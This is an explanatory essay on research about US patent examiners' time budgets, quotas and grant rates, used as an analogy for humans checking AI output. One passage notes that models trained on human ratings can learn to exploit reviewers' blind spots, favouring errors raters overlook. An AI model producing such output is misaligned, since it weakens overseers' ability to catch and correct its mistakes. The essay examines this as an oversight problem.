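# AI-assisted reviewers under time pressure: what research on examiners says about human oversight

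## What do patent examiners do, and why compare them with people who check AI output?

Human oversight of AI often depends on one reviewer, who reads what an AI system has produced and approves, corrects or rejects it. The work may be computer code, a legal summary or a proposed decision on someone's benefits. Patent examiners are officials with a similar job. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, which lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention for up to 20 years. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) employed 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024. That year it received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

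Examiners are useful to study because the patent office keeps detailed records of their decisions, gives each of them a known number of hours per case, and assigns cases with little regard to their merits. If one examiner approves far more applications than another, differences between their applications are therefore unlikely to be the reason. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, collected the files of 1.4 million applications decided by July 2012.

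### One application, step by step

The two main parts of a patent application are the specification, which describes the invention, and the claims, a numbered list that defines the scope of the right the applicant wants. For example, Hans Oetiker applied for a patent on an improved hose clamp, and the dispute over his application reached the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which described it in *In Re Hans Oetiker* (1992). Oetiker already had a patent on a metal clamp. His new version added a hook that held the clamp in position before assembly and released itself when the clamp tightened.

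Today a contractor would first classify such an application by technology. The application would then go to an art unit, a small group of examiners who work in the same field, where a supervisor would assign it to one of them. USPTO officials told GAO that supervisors base assignments on each examiner's workload, not on the difficulty of the case or the examiner's skills. Frakes and Wasserman describe the assignment as generally random.

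The examiner then follows the order of work in *Patent Examination Process*, a section of the USPTO's manual. The first step is to work out exactly what the applicant claims. Next, the examiner searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications, and compares it with the claims. A claim fails for lack of novelty if a single earlier document covers all of it. Obviousness takes longer to establish because the examiner has to start from a document that covers part of the invention, find others that supply the rest, and explain why a person of ordinary skill in the field would have combined them. Other grounds for rejection, such as an unclear description, need no prior art.

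In Oetiker's case, the examiner combined the earlier clamp patent with a patent on a plastic hook-and-eye fastener for clothes, reasoning that garments commonly use hooks.

The first round ends in an office action, a written decision with reasons for any rejection. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, 72 percent of applications had at least one claim rejected for obviousness. The applicant can then amend the claims or argue back. Oetiker argued that nobody with a hose-clamp problem would look to the garment trade for an answer. After reading the reply, the examiner either allows the patent or issues a final rejection. Even after a final rejection, the applicant can pay for more examination or appeal. Oetiker appealed. The office's appeal board sided with the examiner, but the court reversed because nobody had shown why a clamp maker would consult the makers of clothes fasteners. Of the applications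 Frakes and Wasserman studied, 68 percent ended in a grant. The true success rate of inventions is somewhat higher, because that figure counts an application as a failure if the applicant dropped it and refiled.

Examiners have about 20 hours on average for all of this, and the search can take up to half of it. The time varies with the technology and the examiner's seniority. In GAO's example, the same examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communications. Most of the time is for the first round. One examiner told GAO's auditors about having four hours for a final rejection, even when the applicant had rewritten every claim. The pressure has since grown. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, from November 2026, found that the office was requiring examiners to review more applications, had cut their training and had expanded its AI search tools, all to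 reduce its backlog. The backlog was still about 756,000 applications in August.

### Why approval is the default

The most important legal rule for the comparison with AI is that the examiner has to prove that an invention does not deserve a patent. The Federal Circuit explained in Oetiker's case that the examiner must first present a "prima facie case" against the application, meaning evidence and reasoning that justify rejection unless the applicant can answer them. Without such a case, the applicant gets the patent. Frakes and Wasserman call this a legal presumption of validity. Strictly, the statute attaches that presumption to patents after they issue, and a pending application benefits from the burden of proof, but the effect for the examiner is the same.

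An examiner should reject a claim if it is "more likely than not" unpatentable, according to *Rejection of Claims*, BlueIron IP's copy of a section of the office's manual. Judge Plager wrote in a separate opinion in Oetiker's case that the applicant prevails if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The evidence needs only to slightly favour rejection, but rejecting an application takes much more work than allowing it. An examiner who rejects must state every ground in the first office action, explain each defect clearly and confirm that the prima facie case holds. An examiner who allows may write almost nothing, because giving reasons for allowance "is not mandatory on the examiner's part", according to the USPTO's *Preparation of an Application for Allowance*. The office does want the file to be as complete as is reasonably possible. It expects a statement where the reasons are not evident from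 the record, and it disapproves of stock phrases, such as a bare remark that the claims are believed to be new and nonobvious. But in most cases it considers the earlier exchange of rejection and reply a sufficient explanation.

An examiner who finds nothing therefore grants the same patent whether the search was thorough or hasty. Frakes and Wasserman predicted from this that examiners who run short of time will err towards granting, rather than make more mistakes in both directions. They argued that even a vague, hurried rejection takes longer to write than an allowance, and that it brings a reply which the examiner must then find time to read. It may also lead to an appeal or to awkward questions in a performance review. They went on to find that grant rates rose as examiners' hours shrank, which fits the prediction. Treating those extra grants as mistakes requires assuming, as they openly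 do, that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly. Examiners also wrongly reject applications, as Oetiker's did.

### Two ways to miss a fault

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 cases, of which 40 contain a fault that should lead to rejection or correction and 60 are sound. Approving a faulty case is a miss, and rejecting or changing a sound one is a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of the 40 faulty cases that the reviewer catches. The decision threshold is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting a case.

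| Reviewer | Faults caught (of 40) | Misses | False alarms (of 60) | Approved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 32 | 8 | 6 | 62 |
| Less able to see faults | 24 | 16 | 14 | 62 |
| More willing to approve | 24 | 16 | 2 | 74 |

The careful reviewer detects 80 percent of faults. The other two each detect 60 percent, for different reasons. The less able reviewer has trouble telling good work from bad, so they pass more faults and reject more sound cases. The more willing reviewer can tell the difference as well as the careful one but needs stronger doubts before rejecting a case. More time, training or better tools might help the less able reviewer but would do little for the more willing one, who already has doubts and needs a reason to act on them. A manager who watched only the grant rate would not notice the less able reviewer's problem, because that reviewer approves 62 cases,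 the same number as the careful one, while missing twice as many faults.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate ability from threshold. Let D be the detection rate, F the share of sound cases wrongly flagged, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Ability is d′ = z(D) − z(F), and the threshold is c = −½[z(D) + z(F)]. The careful reviewer scores about 2.1 for ability and 0.2 for threshold. The less able reviewer differs only in ability, which falls to 1.0, and the more willing one differs only in threshold, which rises to 0.8.

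Because the patent office grants applications by default, a shorter search can look like leniency. An examiner who cuts a search short finds fewer faults but has no reason to raise more false alarms. If this examiner catches 24 faults and still raises only 6 false alarms, approvals rise from 62 to 70, as they would with a more lenient examiner, but the cause is a reduced ability to detect faults (d′ is now about 1.5). A rising grant rate is therefore poor evidence of leniency unless someone has also counted missed faults and false alarms.

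Three failures often discussed in AI oversight fit the same scheme. The first, *automation bias*, means accepting a machine's wrong advice, or overlooking a fault because the machine did not flag it. For example, an AI tool might flag 30 of the 40 faulty cases and miss 10. Working alone, the careful reviewer would have caught 32 of the 40, including 8 of those 10. With the tool, the reviewer catches all 30 flagged cases but only 1 of the other 10. The total falls only from 32 to 31, but the detection rate among the cases the tool missed falls from 80 percent to 10 percent.

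*Rubber-stamping* is approval without an examination that could have changed the decision. In a batch of 100 cases with 40 faults, a rubber-stamper approves every case, missing all 40 faults and raising no false alarms, however well they could have reviewed the cases. If the batch had no faults, their results would be the same as those of a diligent reviewer who raised no false alarms.

*Leniency drift* is a gradual slide from the first row of the table to the third, in which a reviewer becomes more willing to approve and better submissions do not explain the change. Better submissions can raise the approval rate on their own. If only 20 of the cases were faulty, the careful reviewer would approve 76 of the 100 with no change of habits.

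### The two jobs side by side

People who check AI output also tend to find it easier to approve than to object. Accepting a draft takes a click, while objecting means finding the fault and then explaining or repairing it. This burden comes from how their employers have arranged the work, not from a statute, and employers could arrange it differently.

In both jobs, reviewers may not fully understand the material they check. Examiners told GAO that some applications involve technologies that hardly existed when they earned their degrees, and that others combine more fields than any one examiner knows. An employee who approves an AI's statistical analysis, or its code in an unfamiliar language, faces much the same difficulty.

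Patent examiners and people who check AI output both hear little about their past mistakes. A bad patent usually comes to light only if someone disputes it. GAO cites an estimate that courts find about 40 percent of the patents challenged before them invalid. But few patents reach court, and the USPTO notes that weak ones may be over-represented there because accused infringers often prefer to license the strong ones. Similarly, a wrong figure in an AI-written report goes undetected if nobody looks at it again.

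In both patent examination and AI, what reviewers tend to approve can shape the work they are later given. Examiners have complained of applicants who file very broad claims and rewrite them heavily after the first office action, when the examiner has less time. In a USPTO survey, examiners attributed this to a wish "to force an allowance". Agency officials gave a more innocent explanation, that applicants often do not know what an invention is worth when they file and only later find it worth the cost of careful drafting. AI output can come to exploit reviewers' weaknesses without any such motive, because developers train models partly on human ratings, and this training can favour whatever raters tend to approve, including errors they tend to overlook.

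Checking AI output differs from examining patents in two important ways. An AI system can produce more in an hour than a reviewer can read in a day, so reviewers may have only minutes per item. Frakes and Wasserman list time budgets of 10.2 to 45.1 hours per application, and a pattern that holds in that range may not hold at five minutes. Patent applications also have many authors, whose mistakes are mostly their own, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of outputs. Reviewers can look for that mistake everywhere once they recognise it, but until then they will miss it every time, so 16 missed errors may all be the same mistake.

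Reviewers of AI output can also use checks that examiners mostly can't. They can run the code, or ask the model the same question again and see whether the answer changes. These checks could raise the detection rate without any extra reading, though repeating the question won't expose an error that the model makes consistently.

The similarity between the two jobs is a hypothesis that only evidence on AI review can test. If it is right, people who check AI output in a hurry should approve more faulty work without rejecting much more sound work. It would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, if hurried reviewers also rejected much more sound work, or if quick tests of the output made up for the lost reading time.

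## Does less time per case make examiners approve more bad applications?

The US patent office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion cuts their time per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. An examiner promoted from grade GS-7 to grade GS-14 ends up with about half the time for the same application. In artificial intelligence, the allotted time falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4, and in compound tools, one of the simplest fields, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2.

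Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to study how time pressure affects reviewers. In their 2017 study, they tracked nearly 9,000 examiners across 1.16 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and measured whether the same examiner approved more of them after each promotion.

### Comparing examiners with themselves

Comparing the grant rates of junior and senior examiners could mislead, because the two groups contain different people. Suppose strict examiners grant 50 percent of their cases at GS-12 and 53 percent at GS-13, while lenient ones grant 80 percent and 83 percent. Promotion raises everyone's rate by 3 points. But if nine in ten GS-12 examiners are strict and nine in ten GS-13 examiners are lenient, the average rate is 53 percent at GS-12 and 80 percent at GS-13, so promotion seems to add 27 points.

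The study avoids this problem with a regression, an equation that splits each outcome into separate contributions. In simplified form it is:

G = α + μ(examiner) + τ(year) + β(grade) + θ(experience) + ε

G is 1 if the examiner grants the application and 0 if not. α is a common starting level, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained about a single case. μ is the examiner fixed effect, a personal baseline that removes everything about an examiner that stays the same throughout their career, such as a strict temperament or the training they received when they joined. τ is the year fixed effect, which removes changes that affect the whole office in a given year, such as a court ruling that makes patents harder to get. β, the study's main estimate, is how much more often examiners grant at a given grade than at GS-7. θ is the corresponding difference for years of service, and some versions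 of the equation leave it out.

Neither fixed effect controls for changes that happen when an examiner is promoted. Promotion changes the hours allowed per case, but it also changes pay and, at some grades, supervision.

| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Hours, average of all fields | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (points) | Same, with experience separated (points) |
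|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 23.9 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 21.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 19.2 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 16.7 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | 15.5 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 14.1 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

The grant rate rose with each GS grade. At GS-14 it was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7, a large difference given the average grant rate of 68 percent. When the analysis controlled for years of service, the difference was 10.3 points.

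The two figures differ because most examiners pass through the lowest grades in their first few years, when their grant rates rise anyway. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that examiners with two or three years of service have grant rates about 7 points higher than newcomers at the same grade. The smaller figure is therefore probably the better guide to the effect of time, but it depends on a simplification. An examiner's joining year and the current year together determine length of service, so the equation cannot separately measure the effect of every year of experience. The study instead groups years of service in pairs, treating an examiner with two years' service like one with three.

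### Fewer obviousness rejections and weaker patents

If examiners were short of time, obviousness rejections should decline first because they are the most laborious part of the job. On average, obviousness accounted for 45 percent of the grounds for rejection in the data. That share was 5.0 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 4.6 points lower after separating out the effect of experience. Rejections on other grounds levelled off but did not fall.

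Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, they found 55 percent of the prior art listed in a granted patent, and the applicant supplied the rest. The examiners' share was 5.1 percentage points lower at GS-14, but only 2.0 points lower after accounting for experience. Frakes and Wasserman call this share a crude measure of effort. It would also fall if applicants listed more documents.

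These results suggest that examiners' detection rate fell. If they had only raised their threshold for rejecting an application, they would probably have made fewer doubtful rejections of every kind, including those that take little time.

To test whether the extra patents were bad ones, the study used decisions by the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend much more on each application. It covered 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to both offices. Both offices granted patents on 44 percent of these inventions. The chance of both granting one was 7.0 percentage points lower if the US examiner had granted the patent at GS-14 instead of GS-7, again with the effect of experience separated out. So as examiners approved more, the average patent got weaker. Either the additional patents were worse than the rest, or hurried examiners were also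 letting applicants keep broader claims than they deserved.

### Examiners become stricter with experience

In an earlier study, published in 2012, Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat reached a different conclusion about senior examiners. Using about 10,000 applications filed in January 2001, they found that grant rates rose steadily with examiners' years of service. They could not tell whether individual examiners became more lenient over their careers, because they compared different examiners in a single month and had no data on promotions. They acknowledged that less time per application, or differences between examiners who stay and those who leave, might explain part of the pattern.

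Frakes and Wasserman found the same pattern in their data, then tested what explained it. Examiners with 14 or more years of service had a grant rate 34 percentage points higher than those in their first two years. The gap shrank to 11 points after they accounted for when each examiner had joined and how long they stayed in total, because people hired in the early 1990s had granted more often throughout their careers. It fell to 3 points after they also accounted for grade, and therefore for hours per application. The gap disappeared when they compared each examiner only with their own earlier record.

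In that last comparison, the grant rate first rises with experience, holds steady until about the fifth year and then falls back to where it started. The decline is clearer within a single grade, where the hours per case stay fixed. When examiners reached GS-14, their grant rate was about 8 percentage points higher than in their first years at GS-12. Among those who stayed at GS-14 for nine years or more, the rate ended up over 5 points lower than when they entered the grade. Obviousness rejections moved the opposite way, dropping at each promotion and recovering afterwards.

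The authors think examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, until another promotion leaves them less time to do so. The evidence is best for GS-14, where examiners stay for 4.5 years on average. Few examiners spend that long at GS-12 or GS-13, and those who do may be unusual.

Senior examiners approved more applications than junior examiners did. Much of the difference arose because the office had hired the senior examiners in a more generous period and later gave them less time per case. Reviewers who grow more lenient over time are therefore not necessarily to blame.

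### Could something other than time explain the jumps?

The most serious alternative explanation is reduced supervision. Junior examiners need a senior colleague's signature on their decisions. Partway through GS-13 they may start signing first office actions alone, and at GS-14 they can sign everything, so the last two promotions in the table bring less supervision as well as less time. But grant rates also rose at the four earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same.

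Supervisors might still have informally relaxed their scrutiny when examiners were promoted. Frakes and Wasserman doubt it, partly because an examiner who was slacking would have no special reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. This argument is weaker than it looks, since someone avoiding work would presumably avoid the hardest work first. Their better argument is that grant rates fall again in the years after a promotion, so supervisors would have had to relax suddenly and then slowly tighten up after each promotion.

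The promotion from GS-12 to GS-13 gives the cleanest test because the rules on signing do not change and examiners often spend several years at these grades, which helps to separate the effect of time per case from that of experience. In artificial intelligence, this promotion cuts the hours per case by 13 percent. The grant rate rose by 3.3 percentage points, or by 1.7 after accounting for experience.

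The data do not fit the idea that the office promotes examiners just when they start approving more applications, which might happen because approvals clear cases quickly. Before promotion to GS-14, grant rates fell by 1.6 points and then stayed roughly level. They rose by 1.8 points in the two years after it. That rise is much smaller than 18.6 points, but it covers only one of six promotions and matches the main analysis's figure for that step. The examiners who rose fastest also tended to grant less often than slow risers, although the difference was not statistically significant once the study allowed for grade and other factors.

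Grant rates jump at promotion instead of rising gradually, and the additional patents do worse abroad than the others, so the increase probably doesn't come from experienced examiners getting better at recognising good inventions. Higher pay doesn't explain it either, because examiners also get raises within a grade, and their grant rates do not rise with those. Senior examiners also did not seem to receive easier cases. From GS-11 upwards, the share of applications from large companies barely changed, and the share that applicants had already filed in Europe and Japan did not change significantly at any grade.

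Less time per case is the most likely cause, but it is less certain how much of the rise at the top two steps comes from lost time and how much from lost supervision.

### How many of the extra patents were invalid?

Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. That calculation uses their larger estimates, which don't separate out the effect of experience. Their smaller estimates give a fall of about 7 points, or roughly 21,000 patents out of 300,000 decisions. They also get a smaller rise in the grant rate when they use the examiner's grade at the first office action instead of the final decision, and they treat that result as a lower bound.

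These figures don't measure how many invalid patents were granted, because examiners with more time can also refuse applications wrongly. If the junior examiners were too strict, some of the extra grants at higher grades would be correct.

The foreign decisions make that unlikely as a general explanation. Suppose an examiner with 100 applications grants 60 at GS-7 and 70 at GS-14, and half of the first 60 inventions would succeed in both Europe and Japan. If the success rate then drops by 7 points, to 43 percent, about 30 of the 70 would succeed, the same number as before, so all ten additional patents would have failed in at least one of the two offices. The 7-point estimate is uncertain. If the true drop were only 3 points, about three of the ten would have succeeded, but the additional patents would still be much weaker than the original 60.

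But in this example half of the ordinary patents also fail abroad, and that doesn't mean half of all US patents are invalid. Applicants may give up on a foreign application for business reasons. The check shows that the extra patents were worse than average, but not how many of them broke US law.

The study also covers only inventions that the US office approved. It gives good evidence that hurried examiners approve more weak applications, but little evidence about whether time pressure makes them reject more or fewer sound ones.

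### The same test on drug patents

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, applied a similar method to drug patents. A drug company usually patents the active ingredient first and later adds what the authors call secondary patents, on features such as the dose or how patients take the drug. These can keep cheaper generic versions off the market for longer. The authors expected time to matter most for secondary patents. An examiner can search for a chemical structure fairly quickly, but deciding whether a slow-release form of a known drug is obvious takes a wider search and more judgement.

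They judged validity by the European office's decision on the same invention. The European office had approved 84 percent of the secondary patents and 92 percent of those on active ingredients. For secondary patents, its approval rate was about 10 points lower when the US examiner was at GS-14 rather than GS-11. The researchers conclude that 50 percent more time would cut the share of invalid secondary patents by 10 percentage points. But they report nearly 25 hours at GS-11 and under 18 at GS-14, so the real difference in time was probably closer to 40 percent.

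This time they knew the exact day of each promotion, so they could track quality quarter by quarter. Quality was steady before a promotion, but for about six months afterward the European approval rate of new secondary patents was more than 10 percentage points lower. Within a year, the rate had returned to its earlier level.

Time pressure alone does not easily explain the recovery, because examiners did not get the hours back. They may have learned to work within the new limit. Frakes and Wasserman also consider that examiners might slack off for a while to celebrate a promotion, in which case extra hours would do little good.

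One of their two further tests uses a change in February 2010, when the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whatever their grade. Over the next two years, the European approval rate for secondary patents was 9.1 percentage points higher than in the two years before. This supports the time explanation, but the effect is suspiciously large. Two hours is about a tenth of the time allotted for a drug application, yet it appears to have had almost as much effect as the whole difference between GS-14 and GS-11. There was no comparison group, and the office changed its system of work credits and its performance appraisals in the same year.

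The other test compares secondary patents with patents on active ingredients, where promotion seemed to make no difference, as the authors had predicted. However, they had only 624 such patents, and the contrast between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

The drug study strengthens the case that quality drops when an examiner suddenly has less time. It is weaker evidence about how long the drop lasts, and therefore about how much a permanent increase in hours would help.

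### The extra time examiners got in 2019

In 2019 the patent office gave examiners about 9 percent more time per case on average. It told GAO that the number of office actions that failed to meet legal requirements had since fallen 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal year 2023.

These two numbers are poor evidence that more time helped, though it may well have. They are counts of bad decisions, which depend on how many decisions quality reviewers checked. If reviewers had looked at 15,000 office actions in the first year and 11,000 in the last, the error rate would have been 18 percent both times. The comparison also begins in fiscal year 2020, after the office had reconsidered its time budgets, so it may lack a true baseline.

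In 2021 the office also gave quality the same weight as output in examiners' appraisals, and it was adding AI features to its search system in those years. If the error rate did fall, any of these changes could have been the reason.

GAO found that the office had not rigorously evaluated how examination time affects compliance with the law. In its response, the office cited its work on examiners' time as an example of good evaluation. GAO accepted that the office had made efforts in some areas but did not change its recommendation.

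Some applications received more extra time than others, depending partly on their complexity. The office could therefore have run a better test by comparing error rates over the same years in fields that gained a lot of time and fields that gained little. This would have cancelled out changes that affected all examiners equally. The clearest evidence about the increase is that examiners still reported having too little time in surveys from 2021 to 2023. In October 2025, the office raised examiners' quotas, which leaves them less time per application.

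### Is more time worth the money?

Even if extra hours prevent bad patents, they may cost more than they save. Very few patents ever lead to a lawsuit or a licence, so Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that it is cheaper to let the courts study those few closely than to pay for a thorough examination of every application. To estimate the effect of doubling examiners' time, he assumed that the office would issue 10 percent fewer patents, that litigation costs would fall by 10 percent, and that applicants' legal bills would double.

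Frakes and Wasserman, in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced these assumptions with estimates from the promotion data. In their 2019 reply, doubling examiners' time leads to 27 percent fewer patents and 44 percent lower litigation costs. It costs the office $660 million a year and brings benefits of $904 million:

| Yearly benefit of doubling examiners' time | Value ($ million) |
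|---|---|
| Fewer patent lawsuits | 491 |
| Fewer challenges before the office's own appeal board | 112 |
| Lower legal fees for applicants | 301 |
| Total | 904 |

The result depends heavily on the last item, the savings on lawyers' fees. Frakes and Wasserman found that applications took fewer rounds of argument when examiners had more time, and they counted the fees this would save. But when they compare their figures with Lemley's, they say they conservatively assume no such saving. Without it, the benefits come to $603 million, less than the cost. The discount rate also matters because the lawsuits are years away. At 7 percent a year instead of 3, the savings on lawsuits and challenges fall to about $502 million.

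The benefits may also be larger. The estimated savings on litigation range from $432 million to $2.3 billion before discounting, depending on how much money is at stake in a typical lawsuit. The calculation also leaves out the harm that invalid patents do without reaching court, for example when a company pays for a licence it should not need or stays out of a market. Lemley's conclusion now looks less certain, but the reply has not clearly overturned it.

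The case for giving examiners more time is stronger for secondary drug patents. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50 percent more time would cost about $20 million a year, save $44 million in litigation, and bring generic drugs to market earlier by a combined 18.5 years across all affected products. The generics estimate assumes that the 10-point improvement in validity would last, which is the least secure part of their evidence.

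Lemley's reasoning also applies to AI output. A quick review can be sensible if a later check, such as testing before release, will catch the errors that matter, but it is much harder to defend if no one else will check the output afterward.

Patent office officials argue against more time on different grounds, telling GAO that additional hours bring diminishing returns and that applicants seem satisfied with the current speed and quality. Applicants' satisfaction is weak evidence of quality, because an applicant who wrongly receives a patent has no reason to complain.

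The claim about diminishing returns is more plausible. In the promotion data with experience separated out, the average budget falls from 27.5 hours at GS-7 to 16.7 at GS-13, and each lost hour goes with a rise of about 0.6 points in the grant rate. Over the last two steps, from 16.7 hours to 14.1, each lost hour goes with a rise of about 1.4 points. On these figures, an extra hour would lower the grant rate more than twice as much for the most hurried examiners as for those with more time. Some of the difference may come from the signing authority that examiners gain at the last two steps, and when experience is not separated out, the effect of an hour is about the same throughout.

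If returns diminish in this way, senior examiners are far from the point where more time stops helping. GS-14 examiners alone decide about a third of all applications. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office should perhaps give its higher grades the largest increases in time, rather than adding the same amount for everyone.

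## How do quotas, bonuses and deadlines change reviewers' decisions?

The patent office turns each examiner's time budget into a quota. Every two weeks and every quarter, it compares the examiner's finished work with a target based on their grade, technology area and hours worked. Examiners who keep missing the target can lose their jobs, and most have to beat it to earn a promotion or a bonus, as Frakes and Wasserman explain in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (2024).

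### What the count system rewards

The patent office measures output in counts, which are credits that examiners earn for completing steps of the work. The first office action earns 1.25 counts and each later one earns up to 0.5, according to GAO. The first action earns the same credit whether it allows the patent or rejects it. The office gives the first action more credit because it wants a complete examination at the start, including every objection.

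After the first action, examiners have traditionally earned credit for disposing of the case, which happens when they allow the application or when the applicant abandons it or pays for another round. A second non-final rejection, which an examiner may have to write after overlooking something in the first, does not count. An allowance closes the case at once, but after a rejection the examiner has to wait for the applicant to give up or pay again. Frakes and Wasserman's *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013) quotes an examiner who complained to a 2005 review that the schedule was "highly biased toward early allowances". The office revised the credits in 2010, but an allowance is still the quickest way to close a case.

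The low credit for later rounds also helps any applicant who files very broad claims and rewrites them after the first action. If half a count corresponds to the four hours that one examiner described, the 1.25 counts for a first action correspond to ten hours. Suppose a clamp maker first claims every hose clamp with a hook. The examiner spends the ten hours finding older clamps with hooks and rejects the claim. The applicant then limits the claim to a hook with a particular curve, a spring release and a coating. The earlier search hardly covers these features, so the examiner needs a new search and a new argument about whether anyone would have combined them. One examiner told GAO that such a case is "essentially a new application", for much less credit.

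The rules offer some protection by letting examiners make a rejection final even on a new ground, if the applicant's changes made that ground necessary. This only helps examiners who have had time to find the new ground.

Long reading lists can also use up examiners' time. Applicants must disclose the earlier patents they know to be relevant, and examiners complained to GAO that some lists were too long to read. Agency officials suggested that applicants may list so much because they fear being accused of hiding something. In 2024 the patent office studied how much the lists matter, using 36 experienced examiners. When an application listed more than 100 documents, the list took three to four hours to check in 41 percent of cases and less than an hour in 29 percent. In a follow-up trial, some of the examiners decided the case first and read the list afterwards. About 93 percent of them left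 their first action unchanged. These preliminary results suggest that a padded list usually takes up the examiner's time without changing the decision.

### What examiners told the auditors

For its April 2025 report, GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners, grouped by experience and technology. The examiners said their office cares more about output than quality. They receive bonuses for meeting or beating their output and timeliness targets, but no similar bonus for quality. Quality counts in their appraisals, and supervisors score a sample of their work, but one examiner said of the difference in consequences, "if you don't meet [output] you are gone from the job."

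An examiner with an unusually hard case may ask a supervisor for more time, but examiners in all six groups said extra time was difficult to get. One called asking for it "a cardinal sin" in their art unit, and another had not known it was possible. A third said examiners typically got one or two extra hours, and perhaps four at most, for cases that needed many more.

Some examiners told GAO that they therefore make extra time by working unpaid hours or by examining applications during paid leave. Working during leave gives them more time per case because leave lowers the quota. For example, an examiner who gets 20 hours per case and works 80 hours in two weeks must finish four cases. One day of leave cuts the quota to 3.6 cases, so if the examiner works through that day anyway, each case gets about 22 hours.

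This habit affects how to read the promotion studies, which measured the hours the office allots, not the hours examiners work. If senior examiners make up some of the lost time at home, a promotion cuts their actual time per case by less than it cuts their allotted time. Each hour actually lost would then affect the grant rate more than the studies imply.

The focus groups are good evidence of what examiners believe their employer rewards. Employees who want lower targets have a reason to complain about them, but the office's own surveys, each sent to more than 700 randomly selected examiners, contain the same complaints. GAO had also found a similar emphasis on output in 2016. However, GAO did not measure how common unpaid work is, and estimating how many decisions would have been different under other rewards requires data on the decisions themselves.

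### Work finished on the last day

The Commerce Department, which oversees the patent office, worried that examiners were putting off work until the end of each quota period and then rushing it. Frakes and Wasserman (2020) tested this in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* and found that examiners submitted nearly half of all first-round reviews on the last day of the two-week period. If the reviews had been spread evenly over the ten working days, a tenth would have come in that day.

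Examiners in a last-minute rush were less likely to approve applications, despite the default in favour of granting. In the three years before a 2011 reform, examiners at GS-14 approved 5 percent of applications at the first review if they finished that review on the last day, and 23 percent if they finished it earlier.

Frakes and Wasserman call the extra refusals "shotgun" rejections. The examiner might cite an article that does not really describe the invention. The applicant can easily answer such a rejection, but the examiner still gets the first-action credit on time and a second chance to look at the case properly. Allowing the application would also have earned the credit, but that decision would have been final.

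The same authors had found in their work on time budgets that hurried examiners lean towards granting. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of time shortage. An examiner who is short of hours on every case gains little by postponing one, because the next fortnight will be just as crowded, whereas one who has only left too much work until the deadline can expect more time later.

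The 2011 reform tested this explanation. The office kept the two-week quota but began scoring examiners on the average number of days they took per action. This score made up 20 percent of their appraisal and determined who received a quarterly bonus of 0.25 to 0.75 percent of salary. Examiners who met the targets all year received a further 0.5 to 1 percent. An examiner now had a reason to finish a review on Wednesday even if the quota was not due until the following Monday.

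Frakes and Wasserman compared first reviews by GS-14 examiners in the three years before and after the change:

| | Before, last day | Before, other days | After, last day | After, other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first reviews | 41.5% | 58.5% | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Approved at first review | 5.0% | 23.4% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Approved in the end | 73.8% | 78.2% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Average days from first review to outcome | 333 | 252 | 262 | 240 |
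| Outcome at odds with the European office | 32.8% | 31.9% | 28.6% | 28.8% |

Before the reform, last-day reviews led to 18 fewer approvals per 100 applications in the first round, but only about 4 fewer in the end. When the researchers compared each examiner's last-day cases only with that examiner's other cases, the final gap was between 1 and 3 percentage points. Examiners seem to have reversed most of the hasty rejections. The main harm was a delay of about 80 days in reaching an outcome. Some applicants may also have given up after an undeserved rejection, which would explain part of the remaining gap.

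The reform halved the share of last-day reviews, and the difference in first-round approvals disappeared. The share had hardly changed for years, then fell within a few months of the new scoring system. The office had also changed its central quality checks in October 2010, but those checks did not affect individual appraisals, and their timing fits the fall less well.

It is less clear that the examiners had been procrastinating. They might instead have done the simple applications first and kept the borderline ones for the end, hoping to find better evidence. Frakes and Wasserman accept that this could explain part of the pattern. Their best evidence for procrastination is that last-day reviews jumped as soon as examiners began working from home. Working at home makes it easier to put things off, but gives examiners no obvious reason to sort cases differently.

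A grant rate also cannot show whether the first rejection improved the patent. Even a weak rejection may lead an applicant to narrow the claims, so some rounds that look like wasted work may have produced a narrower patent than an immediate grant would have.

The researchers found no loss of accuracy from the speed bonus. They again judged accuracy against the European office's decisions, this time counting wrong refusals as well as wrong grants. They compared GS-14 examiners with examiners at lower grades, who have less control over their timing because they must wait for a supervisor's signature. The GS-14 examiners became quicker, with no rise in either kind of error. But the new bonus also applied to the lower grades, so the comparison would miss any harm that affected everyone equally. It also covers only applications that were filed in Europe as well, about a third of the total.

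### When the office earns more by approving

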